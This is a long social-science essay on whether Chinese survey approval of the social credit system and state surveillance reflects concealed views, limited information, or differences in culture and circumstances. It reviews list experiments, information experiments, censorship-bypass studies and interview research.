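### Who hides their views

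Carter and her co-authors found the largest concealment among ethnic minorities. In their list experiments, support for Xi was about 20 points higher among Han respondents than among minority respondents. But when asked directly in June 2020, minority respondents were about 5 points more likely than Han respondents to say they supported him. Minority respondents therefore seem to have overstated their support by roughly 25 points more than Han respondents did.

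The article reports that minorities consistently gave more favourable direct answers than Han respondents, but in the November results in its appendix, Han respondents were about 3 points more supportive. Estimated concealment in November was still about 17 points greater among minorities. The sizes of these differences are very uncertain. Each survey had only about 180 to 240 minority respondents, split between control and treatment groups, and a simple subtraction between groups this small has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The researchers used a statistical model that gives more precise estimates but requires further assumptions.

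"Minorities" is also a broad category, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uighurs. The Chinese state has used facial recognition to track Uighurs, so the people with the most reason to object to the technology are mostly missing from the approval figures. Those who do respond may be among the least free to answer honestly.

The evidence for other groups conflicts. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Carter and her co-authors found no clear pattern by income or urban residence. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, while those with low incomes did not. They suggest that richer people have benefited more from the system and have more to lose. Li and colleagues found overstatement in every group they examined except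 the poorest fifth.

If this is right, caution may explain part of the finding that people with higher incomes approve more of social credit. Well-off respondents may be more careful about what they say, and a direct question records a cautious answer as approval.

### How concealment distorts explanations

Li and colleagues studied this problem in detail. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of people with public health insurance trust local officials, and so do half of those without it. Among people who distrust officials, 30 percent of the insured claim to trust them, compared with 10 percent of the uninsured. A direct question would then show 65 percent trust among the insured and 55 percent among the uninsured. A researcher could conclude that insurance makes people trust officials, when it only makes them more likely to hide their distrust.

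Li and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in real data. When asked directly, people with health insurance, pension insurance or a rural pension reported more trust in county officials than people without them. In the list experiment, the estimated differences were close to zero or negative. None of the list estimates was statistically significant, and list experiments are noisy enough to hide a modest effect, but the estimates from direct answers were significantly larger than those from the list.

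Researchers cannot correct for concealment by knowing which groups tend to conceal, because earlier studies disagree about which groups those are. Comparing the same person's answers at different times works better. If she exaggerates her trust by the same amount each time, the difference between her answers shows how her views changed. Li and colleagues used this method to study rural pensions and got a result close to that of the list experiment. Matching people with similar characteristics did not help. Kostka surveyed each respondent only once, so researchers cannot compare her respondents' answers over time.

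Li and colleagues also reanalysed Nicholson and Huang's survey. When asked directly, people with stronger Confucian values reported more trust in the central government, but in the list experiment the relationship was no longer statistically significant. This bears on the claim that Chinese respondents approve of state systems because they have a different conception of order. Someone who values deference to authority may trust the government more, or may just think it rude to tell a stranger that she doesn't trust it. A correlation between traditional values and directly stated approval can't distinguish between these explanations.

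### Purges, refusals and reaction times

Researchers have also looked for hidden dissent without using list experiments. Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang studied the 2006 purge of Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Liangyu. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex 2020) summarizes their finding that people's answers to sensitive and less sensitive questions about the regime diverged after the purge. A sudden political threat should make people more careful, especially about sensitive questions, so Jiang and Yang took the divergence as evidence of preference falsification. People with high incomes and more education were the most likely to falsify their answers. The study shows that concealment can increase with political events, so an estimate from one year may not hold in another.

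Shen and Truex's index starts with the share of people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer to questions about confidence in the government, democracy and human rights. It then subtracts the share who did so on harmless questions, such as how satisfied they were with their lives. If 12 percent skip the political questions and 4 percent skip the harmless ones, the index is 8 points. The subtraction removes people who skip questions because they find surveys difficult.

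The average was 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies, so people in most authoritarian countries hardly seemed to mind these questions. China was an exception and had some of the highest values in the 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys. Truex now estimates that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable saying in a survey what they think of the regime.

Refusal was more common among women, older people, people with less education, rural residents and people outside the Party. Among the youngest respondents it was about as rare as in Western democracies. Li and colleagues think poorer and less educated people tend to refuse, while better-off people tend to answer but falsify their views. But people also refuse because they don't understand a question, and questions that use political terms such as "democracy" are harder to understand than questions about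 life satisfaction.

Judged by refusal rates, the World Values Survey's question about cameras in public was not very sensitive in China, since almost none of the respondents there declined to answer it. Refusals are less informative in online surveys, because a nervous person can close the page and never appear in the data.

In an implicit association test, respondents sort words on a screen while the researcher measures how quickly they pair a word such as "government" with pleasant or unpleasant ones, so they never have to state an opinion. Haifeng Huang, Chanita Intawan and Stephen Nicholson have used this method to study trust in the Chinese government. Carter and her co-authors object that a person who has learned to be careful may pair "government" with "good" very quickly out of habit rather than affection. The test is also less anonymous than a list experiment because the computer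 records each pairing.

### Whether the correction carries over to social credit

The list experiments in the table measure support for leaders, governments and one constitutional change, not for social credit, facial recognition or AI. Their results therefore can't simply be subtracted from the 80 percent who approved of social credit in Kostka's survey.

Subtracting the international average of 14 points would lower approval in Kostka's survey from 80 to 66 percent. Carter and her co-authors' figures of 28.5 and 25.5 points would lower it to about 52 and 55 percent, and Tang's 4 points would lower it to 76 percent. One could instead assume that the same proportion of supporters is insincere. On average, about 91 percent of respondents expressed support in the 2020 surveys, so 28.5 points amount to roughly 31 percent of supporters. Removing 31 percent of Kostka's supporters would leave approval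 at 55 percent.

The range is too wide to be very useful. An estimate of 76 percent would mean social credit was still very popular, but 52 percent is too close to half to show whether a majority approved, given the margin of error of a list experiment.

The bigger problem is that overstatement depends on the topic. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, it ranged from 5 points for local government to 23 for the term limit, among the same respondents and with the same method. Social credit could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. Most of Kostka's respondents knew it as a commercial score, such as Sesame Credit, which people can criticize with little fear. But some people already avoided certain posts and contacts to protect their scores, and they might well have worried that criticizing the system would count against them too.

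Kostka's respondents could also choose a neutral answer. Nicholson and Huang offered no such option when they asked about trust in government, so anyone unwilling to admit distrust had to express trust. If cautious opponents of social credit chose the neutral answer, the 80 percent already excludes them, and subtracting 14 points would remove some of them twice.

A correction borrowed from another topic can be badly wrong, as the example of facial recognition shows. In 2019, 51 percent of Chinese respondents accepted its use by the government. Subtracting 28.5 points would leave about 23 percent, far below acceptance in Germany, Britain or the United States. It seems unlikely that so many supporters were pretending, since 22 percent of the sample openly objected. The case for a large correction is even weaker for AI, which is a less political topic.

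Researchers could test this directly by putting approval of social credit on one list and a harmless placebo item on another, then asking about both outright in the same survey. With the standard deviation assumed earlier, about 5,000 respondents would give a margin of error of 5 points for the social credit list. Subtracting the placebo gap adds its own error, so keeping the margin at 5 points would take about 10,000 respondents, fewer than in the household survey that Li and colleagues used.

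## Experiments that change what people know

Someone can sincerely approve of social credit without knowing that officials sometimes use it against critics. List experiments can't detect this, because such a person would give the same answer in private. Researchers find out how much approval depends on limited information by telling a randomly chosen group of respondents something the others don't hear, then comparing the groups' support.

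### A message about punished critics

In 2019 Xu, Kostka and Cao ran such an experiment with 750 elite students at three universities in the east, north and west of China, randomly assigning them to four groups. One group read about the use of social credit to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for political repression, for example by punishing a citizen who had criticized the government. A third group read both messages, and a control group read neither.

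Average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about repression lowered it by 12 percent. SCCEI states the fall relative to that average, so support dropped by about 0.9 points, to 6.6. If the figure meant 12 percent of the ten-point scale, support would be 6.3. Both results are above the midpoint, which is 5, or 5.5 if the scale starts at 1.

The fall is good evidence that limited information explains some of the approval. A single message closed more than a third of the gap between 7.5 and the midpoint. If the students had already known about the repression and accepted it, reading about it should have changed little. The result also doesn't fit the idea that fear produces most of the approval. A reminder that the government punishes critics should make frightened people more careful, but these students became more critical.

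But most of the support remained. Students who had just read about a punished critic still favoured the system on average, so ignorance of repression can't be the only reason for approval. It is harder to say how much support would remain if people were fully informed. One message covers only a small part of what a person could learn about blacklists, and fuller reporting might lower support further. It might also raise it again, because a vivid example can make repression seem more common than it is. At least ten local governments had written rules for punishing petitioners and protesters into their schemes, according to SCCEI, but the system as a whole fell well short of complete digital repression.

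Very different reactions can also produce the same average change. Average support would fall by 0.9 points if every student became slightly less enthusiastic, or if 15 percent of them dropped from 8 to 2 and the rest didn't react. In the second case, limited information would explain nearly all the approval among that 15 percent, but it wouldn't explain why the other students approve.

When average support falls by 12 percent, the share of people who approve can fall by a different amount. If individual ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a fall in the average from 7.5 to 6.6 would reduce the share of students above 5 from about 89 percent to about 79 percent. Among the MERICS students, approval of a single citizen score fell much more, by 24 points, perhaps because many of them started just above neutral and a small change of mind was enough to end their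 approval. The experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao is better evidence of the effect of information because it had a control group, but it doesn't show how approval of a concrete scheme would change.

The message about social order did not raise support. With about 190 students per group and the same standard deviation, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a small rise. Support of 7.5 left room for a large rise. The most likely explanation is that the students had already heard the case for the system many times.

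Support fell more among students who got their information only from state media. Xu, Kostka and Cao think the news shocked these students more because they knew less. The limited-information reading predicts this result, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to rely on state media. Those students may have differed in other ways, and if they supported the system more strongly to begin with, their support had more room to fall.

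### What state media report

To see what such students would have learned, Xu, Kostka and Cao examined 646 television scripts and articles that mentioned social credit in China's three most important state media outlets. Only 2.8 percent, or about 18 items, had a negative tone. The others praised the system for building trust and keeping order, or gave neutral facts. One sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression, so even someone who had followed all this coverage would hardly have learned that the system could punish critics.

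The researchers also used a nationwide online survey of 2,028 internet users. Those who knew about social credit through state media supported it more, as did those with little trust in other people. The survey alone can't show that the coverage caused the support, because people who already like the government may prefer its newspapers. MERICS found a similar slant when it asked readers about the coverage. Mainland students who had seen media reports about social credit described them as more positive than students in Taiwan and Germany did.

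State media do report some abuses of surveillance, however. For their own experiment in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Dakeng Chen and Jing Vivian Zhan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong took examples of repression from outlets such as *People's Daily* and China National Radio. These outlets had reported that local governments used cameras to suppress villagers' petitions and health codes to stop people from withdrawing their own money. A Chinese reader could therefore know that local officials misuse technology without connecting this with the term "social credit".

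How the state presents a case also affects how people judge it. In a survey experiment by Pan, Xu and Xu, respondents thought less of a dissident's morals and supported the repression more when an authoritarian government charged the dissident with a non-political crime instead of political activism. The 2019 experiment told students that the citizen had been punished for criticizing the government. In real life, they might have heard that the same citizen was blacklisted for fraud, and approved.

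### Frightening news

People in China also get news from social media, where they can find more varied and sometimes more sensitive information than in newspapers or on television. *Social media, fear, and support for state surveillance* (2023) argues that this news can increase support for surveillance by making people more fearful in general, which makes them want the state to control society more tightly. In the study's survey, people who saw more news on WeChat, China's most popular social media platform, were more fearful, and more fearful people supported social credit more.

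This was a survey of existing habits and attitudes, not an experiment. Anxious people may seek out more news, or something else, such as living in an unsafe area, may make people both anxious and keen on control. The correlations between news and fear and between fear and support also don't show that people who see more news on WeChat support social credit more. If each were 0.3, for example, the path through fear would account for a correlation of only 0.09 between news and support (0.3 × 0.3), and other effects of the news could easily cancel or outweigh it.

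The idea is still a useful check on the limited-information reading, which assumes that people would approve less if they knew more. Learning about punished critics may reduce support for the system, but learning about swindlers and child abductions may increase it. A freer press would report both, so its overall effect on approval is uncertain.

### Debts, cameras and phones

The effect of bad news also depends on what the system monitors. In a framing experiment that Ping Xu and colleagues ran with 1,600 respondents, people who read a Western description of social credit supported it less than people who read a Chinese one, but only if they had read that the system monitors social behaviour. If they had read that it monitors financial behaviour, the two groups supported it about equally.

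Three of the researchers are political scientists at the University of Rhode Island. The university's *PSC Professors examine public support for China’s social credit system* (2026) summarises the results slightly differently, saying that support declines mainly when the system monitors social behaviour, and especially under the Western framing. By this account, respondents had some reservations about social monitoring even without foreign criticism. The four combinations of framing and behaviour averaged at most about 400 readers each, so the Western framing may also have had a small effect on views of financial monitoring that the experiment could not detect.

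The distinction affects how to interpret the 80 percent figure, because most of Kostka's respondents knew social credit as a commercial score. If they were thinking about debts and deposits, critical information might have changed few of their answers. It would have changed more if they had imagined officials recording quarrels with neighbours.

Chen and Zhan found a similar distinction between kinds of surveillance. They ran the same experiment twice in March and April 2023, with 1,049 internet users from one survey company's pool and 1,084 from another's. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state uses it to collect and analyse data on citizens' daily activities, some that it is used to suppress dissent, and some read both. Respondents then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), with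 no neutral option. The table gives average support across all groups, and how far support fell among people who read about both monitoring and repression.

| Measure | Average support (1–4) | Fall after both messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential communities | about 3.3 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phones' locations | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing phone use, such as chats and searches | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

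The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because support for phone surveillance starts from a lower level. Support fell by about 0.13 points on the scale for public cameras and 0.28 for the analysis of phone use. The second drop is about twice the first in points, compared with three times in percentage terms. The two samples gave similar results, which makes a chance finding unlikely.

Knowing about repression barely changes people's support for cameras. Support stayed well above the midpoint of 2.5 even among those who had read that the authorities used cameras to watch property owners for joining a collective protest. Limited information therefore explains little of this support, and a large majority seems to approve of cameras even after hearing of abuses.

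The analysis of phone use was unpopular in any case, with average support below the midpoint, although everyone had read about the benefits of surveillance and the question described a measure for monitoring citizens. Chinese internet users were therefore willing to oppose a form of state surveillance in a survey. Chen and Zhan also controlled for how often each person avoided political questions, using an index like Shen and Truex's, and their main results did not change. This check would miss a person who hides her views by giving false answers, but it is difficult to see why she would hide her views on cameras and not on phones.

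The message about repression alone lowered support for public cameras by 0.11 points. The message about monitoring alone lowered it by 0.05, which could be chance. Chen and Zhan suggest that people already knew the state was watching everyone but knew less about how it used the results against individuals. Party members supported cameras less than other respondents did, and Liu's survey found the same pattern for social credit. Chen and Zhan found that members reacted relatively little to the message about monitoring but strongly to the one about repression.

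Most people in both samples were under 40. University graduates and people registered as urban residents were less willing than others to accept phone tracking, whereas better-off city dwellers were the strongest supporters of social credit in the surveys by Kostka and Liu. Acceptance of phone tracking might be higher in a national sample with more older and rural people.

### Learning something or taking a hint

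A message can change people's answers without teaching them anything. Students who read about a critic being punished may guess that the researchers disapprove of social credit, and lower their rating to match. If so, a 12 percent fall would reflect politeness rather than a change of opinion.

Two results count against this explanation. The message about social order was just as clear a sign that the researchers liked the system, but it did not raise support. And if respondents in the framing experiment had only copied the tone of what they read, the Western framing should have lowered support for financial monitoring too, but it did not. Neither result is conclusive. Students may have taken praise of the system as the standard official line rather than a sign of the researchers' own opinion, and respondents may follow a critical hint only where they can see something to criticize.

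Chen and Zhan also asked people to describe their feelings about digital control in their own words, and used language models to score more than 2,000 answers from very negative to very positive. Scores were 5 percent lower among people who read about monitoring, 7 percent lower among those who read about repression, and 10 percent lower among those who read about both. The reading therefore changed what respondents wrote as well as which survey options they chose, though someone who wanted to please the researchers could also write a critical answer.

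A message may also remind people of something they already know. Support for location tracking fell the most in points, by about 0.3, and pandemic travel restrictions had ended only a few months before Chen and Zhan's survey. The researchers suspect that the message brought back bad memories. In that case, some respondents already knew about the abuse but weren't thinking of it when they answered. That would still be a problem for anyone relying on approval figures, but better information would not solve it.

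Messages can also change people's idea of what others think. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* reports an online experiment in China with videos for and against a law. Critical videos raised people's willingness to send the government critical feedback by 6.6 percentage points, and nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8. These were relative changes of 58 and 42 percent, which implies a baseline of about 11 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers told people how many others viewed the law's critics negatively, and the videos no longer had an effect.

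The viewers had presumably learned as much from the videos as before, but they no longer acted on it. A student who reads about repression in a questionnaire may likewise conclude that criticism of social credit is more common, or more acceptable, than she had thought. Sending feedback to the government is riskier than rating a policy in an anonymous survey, so what others think may matter less for the rating. Still, part of the fall in the 2019 experiment could come from students who already had doubts and now felt free to express them. The fall would then be evidence of preference falsification as well as of limited information.

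None of these survey experiments shows how long the effect lasts. A respondent who lowers her rating a minute after reading about repression may forget the message within a week, or many later news items about honest shopkeepers may outweigh it. To learn whether information changes people's minds permanently, researchers have to follow them for longer and let them find the information themselves.

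### Students with an uncensored internet

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang report an experiment with university students in Beijing that ran from November 2015 to April 2017. They recruited 1,807 students, most of them at one elite university, and set aside the 331 who already used software to get around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. They then gave about two thirds of the rest free access to such software for 18 months.

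Access alone changed very little. Only 55 percent of the students given just the software activated it, even after repeated reminders. When the researchers gave other students a free account with a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week. Regular users of the software spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

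A larger group received the software and encouragement to read foreign news. For two months, the researchers sent these students newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that the sites often reported sensitive events differently. The students still didn't read the sites. The researchers then held four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find quickly on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Among those who had activated the software, reading time on the newspaper's site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

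After the payments ended in March 2016, students in the encouraged group, including those who never activated the software, still spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students with access alone. They read more when there was more censored news. When the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, became public in April 2016, their reading time rose to about two and a half times its usual level. At the end, 23 percent paid to keep the software. Almost 21 percent of the students who had received the software without encouragement also intended to renew it. These students hardly read foreign news, so some of the demand for uncensored internet is clearly for things other than politics.

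Chen and Yang conclude from this sequence of events that the students had not read foreign news earlier because they underestimated how valuable uncensored news would be to them. The students weren't merely unaware of the sites, since the newsletters telling them about the sites had no effect. They can't have lacked all interest in politics, since they kept reading without pay. Fear is also an unlikely reason, because $2.50 is a small reward for taking a serious political risk. The students also knew that the software logged their activity, yet 77 percent of the men who used it visited a pornographic site with it at least once. As the students read more uncensored news, they trusted foreign news outlets more and became willing to pay 34 percent more for access.

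The explanation is convincing for these students, but the sample is biased in its favour. At the elite university, 22 percent of the students who signed up already had such software and took no part in the experiment, so it included only students who had not cared enough to buy the software. Chen and Yang also describe the university as the most liberal in China, and people elsewhere may be more afraid.

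The reading changed what students thought. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that newly exposed students were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and had 21.3 percent less trust in China's government. On a ten-point scale, they rated the country's economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower. They were also 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang ranked all participants across these outcomes together and found that access and encouragement combined had moved the typical student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. The overall shift was modest, but it remained a year after the last payment.

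The researchers' recommendation to read the news can't easily explain these changes. Some students without access to blocked sites received the same newsletters and quizzes, so Chen and Yang could separate the effect of reading the news from the effect of hearing researchers recommend it. They also used a list experiment at the start to check whether students were hiding a lack of complete trust in the central government. About 70 percent lacked complete trust in the list experiment, compared with 69 percent when asked directly, so students seem to have answered openly.

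Chen and Yang did not ask about social credit, which few people had heard of in 2015, but their results are indirectly relevant. In Chen and Zhan's survey, people who trusted the government more were also more accepting of every kind of surveillance. Lasting access to critical news would therefore probably lower approval of social credit by lowering trust, even if no article mentioned blacklists, though we can only guess how far approval would fall.

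The experiment also suggests that approval could stay high if the government stopped blocking foreign websites. News spread only slowly between students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model and found that sensitive knowledge would not spread widely even if many more students had free access, because too few would look for it. If all of them also received encouragement, the whole student population would become informed. The 12 percent fall in the 2019 experiment therefore shows the effect of telling people a fact about repression, which most of them might never see if they were merely free to look it up.

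## Interviews and trust surveys: what order, trust and privacy mean to respondents

Students in the 2019 experiment still favoured social credit on average after reading that officials had used it to punish a critic, but their ratings don't explain why. In interviews, people can say in their own words what they think such a system is for. Interview studies include too few people to show how common a view is, but they are the main evidence for the interpretation that Chinese respondents start from different ideas and experiences of order and trust.

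### Fraud, unsafe food and bad manners

Kostka held 15 interviews alongside her 2018 survey, according to MERICS, though she mentions dozens in her Good Authority article. Her respondents mostly saw social credit as protection against swindlers and companies that sell unsafe food. The phone app Honest Shanghai, for example, let users check whether a restaurant obeyed food safety rules. In *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Kostka adds that bank loans had long been very hard to get in China, and that companies like Ant Financial were filling the gap.

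Few interviewees worried that the state would use the scores to watch them, and many assumed that the security services could see such data anyway. Someone who believes this may strongly dislike surveillance and still want a score, because it brings her benefits and, she thinks, gives the state no information it couldn't already get. Her approval of social credit therefore doesn't show that she cares little about privacy. Kostka thinks many Chinese people do value privacy. According to FES, more than half of Kostka's survey respondents said that using a commercial score had changed their attitude to privacy, though this could mean they came to value it either more or less.

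Some interviewees also thought the scoring methods were unfair and doubted that the same standards would apply to "people in powerful positions". One pointed out how hard it is to repair a low score after a long illness or money troubles. Someone can object to how a scoring system treats people and still accept that the system should exist.

*Hundreds of Chinese citizens told me what they thought* (Wang, 2019) describes 16 months of fieldwork in Shanghai, during which the anthropologist Xinyuan Wang spoke to about 500 people. She spent at least 15 hours with about a third of them, or some 2,500 hours in total. She mostly avoided formal questions and waited for social credit to come up in conversation. Most people seemed to welcome social credit.

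Fraud was again a common reason. A man in his forties was reluctant to let his mother use a smartphone because he expected scammers to cheat her. A woman looking for a nanny installed hidden cameras at home to help her choose a trustworthy one. People complained that someone who had committed an offence in one province could open a business in another the next day, and some hoped that blacklists would stop this.

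Many respondents also assumed that China had imported the idea from the West. They told a story about a Chinese graduate who could not find work in a Western city because her credit record showed she had dodged train fares. A retired teacher who disliked spitting and littering thought things were better in the West because of its "mature credit system". Such stories may well be false, but the people who told them thought China was catching up with Western countries, where people now find China's system alarming.

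In *Living with Digital Surveillance in China*, Ariane Ollier-Malaterre reports similar complaints about public behaviour from her 58 interviews in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu in 2019. She found participants through colleagues at three universities. Trauth-Goik (2023) points out in *Book Review* that half of the interviews were in English and that some participants were foreigners living in China. Her sample therefore leans towards educated people with international contacts.

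Almost every participant mentioned the poor "moral quality" of their fellow citizens, who they said behaved like children. They blamed the same failings for China's "century of humiliation" by foreign powers, and hoped a better-behaved population would win the country respect. They described the government as a parent and technology as a way to make people follow rules. The Conversation's *Digital surveillance is omnipresent in China. Here's how citizens are coping* quotes one participant as saying the blacklist "is just for criminals". This fits the suggestion that better-off people support surveillance because they expect it to target others.

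### Distrust of strangers

In the online survey by Xu, Kostka and Cao, people with little trust in others supported social credit more because they believed it could make society more trustworthy. SCCEI reports that 62 percent of respondents would look at a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. These respondents evidently treat even a friend's score as information about character.

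The figure may exaggerate what respondents would really do. Trauth-Goik and Liu found in their own research that people call blacklisted strangers selfish or criminal but see a blacklisted acquaintance as a victim of circumstance. The survey question doesn't describe the friend's circumstances, so respondents have only the score to go by.

Scores may also fail to produce the trust that supporters hope for. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, a study of economic decisions, reports that people trusted and cooperated with one another less when scores were available.

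*Understanding the trust deficit* (Yao and colleagues, 2017) cites a large Chinese survey, published in 2013, in which fewer than 30 percent of respondents were willing to trust strangers. But Steinhardt, Gong and Delhey (2024), in *Chasing a phantom*, compared 11 survey samples from 1990 to 2020 and found that trust in strangers and neighbours had held steady or risen modestly, so the popular belief that trust has collapsed seems to be wrong.

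They conclude that the need for trust has grown much faster than trust itself. A farmer in 1990 could buy most things from people he knew, but his daughter in the city orders dinner from one stranger and another delivers it. She may trust strangers as much as her father did and still have more reason to want a record of who is honest.

Officials have encouraged the sense of crisis. Steinhardt and Göbel coded more than 1,500 of almost 72,500 posts about social credit on the social media platform Weibo from 2014 to 2021. Accounts linked to the state often used incidents of dishonesty or rudeness to argue that society had lost its norms and needed more surveillance. Such posts got more reactions when they highlighted fraud and punishment, and some private accounts repeated the argument. Few posts raised privacy objections. A respondent in Shanghai who says that fraud is everywhere may therefore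 be speaking from experience, repeating what she has read, or both.

People also have to trust whoever keeps the record. According to SCCEI, respondents in Liu's survey who had more trust in the central government and the political system supported social credit more. Surveys in China usually use the word *xinren* for trust, which the sociologist Rima Wilkes argues may not match the Western concept. That makes it risky to compare levels of trust in China and Germany, but it matters less for comparisons among Chinese respondents, who all read the same word.

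### What "credit" and "privacy" mean in Chinese

The word for "credit" in the social credit system's Chinese name is *xinyong*. Aldendorff notes in *Transforming Society for the Better?* that, unlike the English word, it also covers sincerity, honesty and integrity. A related word, *chengxin*, means honesty and trustworthiness, and describes a virtue more than a rating. English versions of the State Council's 2014 plan translate *chengxin* as "sincerity", which produces puzzling phrases such as "sincerity culture".

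To Chinese respondents, a question about social credit may therefore sound a little like asking whether people should keep their word, and few people would say no to that. English speakers have mostly seen the phrase "social credit" in alarming news stories. Researchers could measure how much the term affects answers by describing the same blacklist to two groups and using the term with only one of them.

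The word for privacy, *yinsi*, has less pleasant associations. Ollier-Malaterre (2023) explains in *Privacy in China* that it has two written forms, which differ in speech only by tone. One means a shameful secret, and the other, which is closer to the English "privacy", means personal matters that someone does not wish to disclose.

Her participants mostly associated privacy with shameful secrets. Their examples of private purchases were medicine, underwear, sex products and weapons. They also kept their income to themselves to avoid losing face or embarrassing people who earned less. They wanted to hide things from people who might judge them, such as parents, colleagues and bosses. Many used WeChat's privacy settings skilfully, but none seemed to think about privacy from the government. If privacy means hiding something shameful, a person who objects to a camera on privacy grounds seems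 to be admitting that she has something to hide.

The evidence about language is weaker than it looks, however. Only 26 of the 58 interviews took place in Mandarin, so more than half of the participants presumably used the word "privacy" or the French *vie privée*. Trauth-Goik criticises the book for its limited discussion of how the choice of language affected the answers. The Civil Code of 2020 also covers more than shameful secrets, defining privacy to include the tranquillity of a person's life and any personal information they do not want others to know. Chinese respondents who saw a threat to their own privacy were much less likely to accept facial recognition, which suggests that they did not associate the word only with embarrassing purchases.

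A larger survey supports Ollier-Malaterre's finding about the government. For *Dreading big brother or dreading big profit?* (2022), Steinhardt, Holzschuh and MacDonald surveyed 1,500 internet users in 2019. Respondents had little concern about the government collecting their data, but those of all social groups and political views worried about companies doing so. They were not much more concerned about the government and companies combining their data. The researchers conclude that people see the state as protecting their personal information.

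Fear could produce a similar result, because it is safer to complain about companies than about the government. But respondents whose political views differed from the state's were only modestly more worried than other respondents about government data collection. They had presumably revealed those views in the same survey, so they must have been willing to give at least some unwelcome answers.

The mainland students surveyed for MERICS, by contrast, worried more about the government than about companies. They had just read about specific schemes that penalize individuals, which may have reminded them of the government's power.

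### Different values or different circumstances

People who explain Chinese approval by "culture" often merge two claims. The first is that Chinese people hold different values and would accept more monitoring than Germans even if both had the same courts, shops and police. The second is that Chinese people want much the same things as everyone else but live with weak courts, frequent fraud and food scandals. If the second claim is right, a German with no other way to recover money from a swindler might also want a blacklist.

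Both claims predict high approval in today's China, so another survey there can't decide between them. The table gives some evidence that could.

| Test | If values differ | If circumstances differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese courts and food inspection improve | Support holds | Support falls |
| Germans consider a scenario with weak courts and frequent fraud | Most still object | Support rises towards the Chinese level |
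| Researchers compare Chinese regions with better and worse courts | Support is similar | Support is higher where courts are worse |
| Chinese people move to a country with reliable courts | They would still like such a system there | They see little need for one there |

Even these tests are imperfect, because values can change when institutions do, and people who emigrate may have disliked surveillance before they left. Existing studies only approximate the tests but offer some clues.

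A culture that nearly everyone in China shares can't easily explain why support for social credit and monitoring varies between groups. Older people approve of social credit more, which could reflect traditional values, but so do city residents and people with more education, who have probably had more contact with other ideas. Users of foreign media support monitoring less, according to SCCEI, and so do Party members. Chinese respondents also accept cameras but oppose the analysis of chats and searches, so they can't simply prefer order to privacy.

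Approval is lower in the countryside, which also counts against the claim about circumstances. If weak institutions fully explained approval, it should be higher there, because rural courts and inspectors are probably less effective. But rural people may know less about the system or benefit less from it, so the comparison doesn't refute the claim.

Ollier-Malaterre rejects the stereotype that Chinese people don't care about privacy because their culture is collectivist. Some of her participants had no concern about their data, some were concerned but felt unable to do anything, and some avoided forbidden videos and comments. She considers this range similar to what researchers find elsewhere. The most concerned participants had usually travelled abroad or worked for multinational companies, which suggests that experience can change attitudes to surveillance.

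Taiwan, which also has a Confucian tradition, provides another check on how much culture explains. On the usual American grade-point scale, grades in the MERICS student survey averaged 2.3 on the mainland, 1.7 in Taiwan and 1.0 in Germany. Taiwan's average is 0.7 points above Germany's, slightly more than half of the mainland's 1.3-point lead over Germany. If Taiwan had the mainland's culture and Germany's circumstances, culture would explain about half of that lead, and circumstances, including censorship, would explain the rest.

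The trust results fit this division. Distrust of strangers was highest on the mainland, which may help explain why students there approved more than the Taiwanese, but it is a poor explanation for why the Taiwanese approved more than the Germans.

This estimate is very rough. The Taiwanese group was small, and some of its members may have disliked the schemes because they associated them with Beijing. Germans are also an unusual comparison group because, as MERICS notes, they are known for caring a great deal about data protection. Some of the difference that seems to come from Chinese culture could therefore come from German culture.

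Singapore has effective courts and little fraud by Chinese standards, but according to Trauth-Goik, research there has also found that people worry more about what peers and relatives know than about the government. Weak courts can't explain that, so a cultural habit or confidence in the government is more likely. Japan and South Korea, however, differ by 23 points in excitement about AI even though they share much of the Confucian tradition.

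For social credit, the claim about circumstances has the better support. People who defend the system mostly talk about fraud, unsafe food and offenders who escape punishment, which would bother people anywhere. Their ideas about whom to hide information from may be more specific to China or the region, though people elsewhere also want privacy from their peers. The same argument works less well for facial recognition, because people in the three Western countries hoped for greater security about as often as people in China. It explains little about chatbots, because weak courts are rarely the reason people use them.

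### Acceptance and resignation

Ollier-Malaterre's participants were less comfortable with surveillance than their arguments for it suggested. Many expressed frustration, fear or anger, and she noted tense body language. She sums up their attitude as "surveillance is good for China; however, I don't like it", and adds that they try to forget about it.

Almost 90 percent of them, or about 52 people, used what she calls mental tactics to keep surveillance at a distance. Some told themselves that nobody was really watching, or that the government wasn't interested in ordinary people like them. Some concentrated on daily life. Others were fatalistic. One participant said, "I don't know how to avoid this risk, I just accept it," and another saw no point in discussing social credit because "we can't change it".

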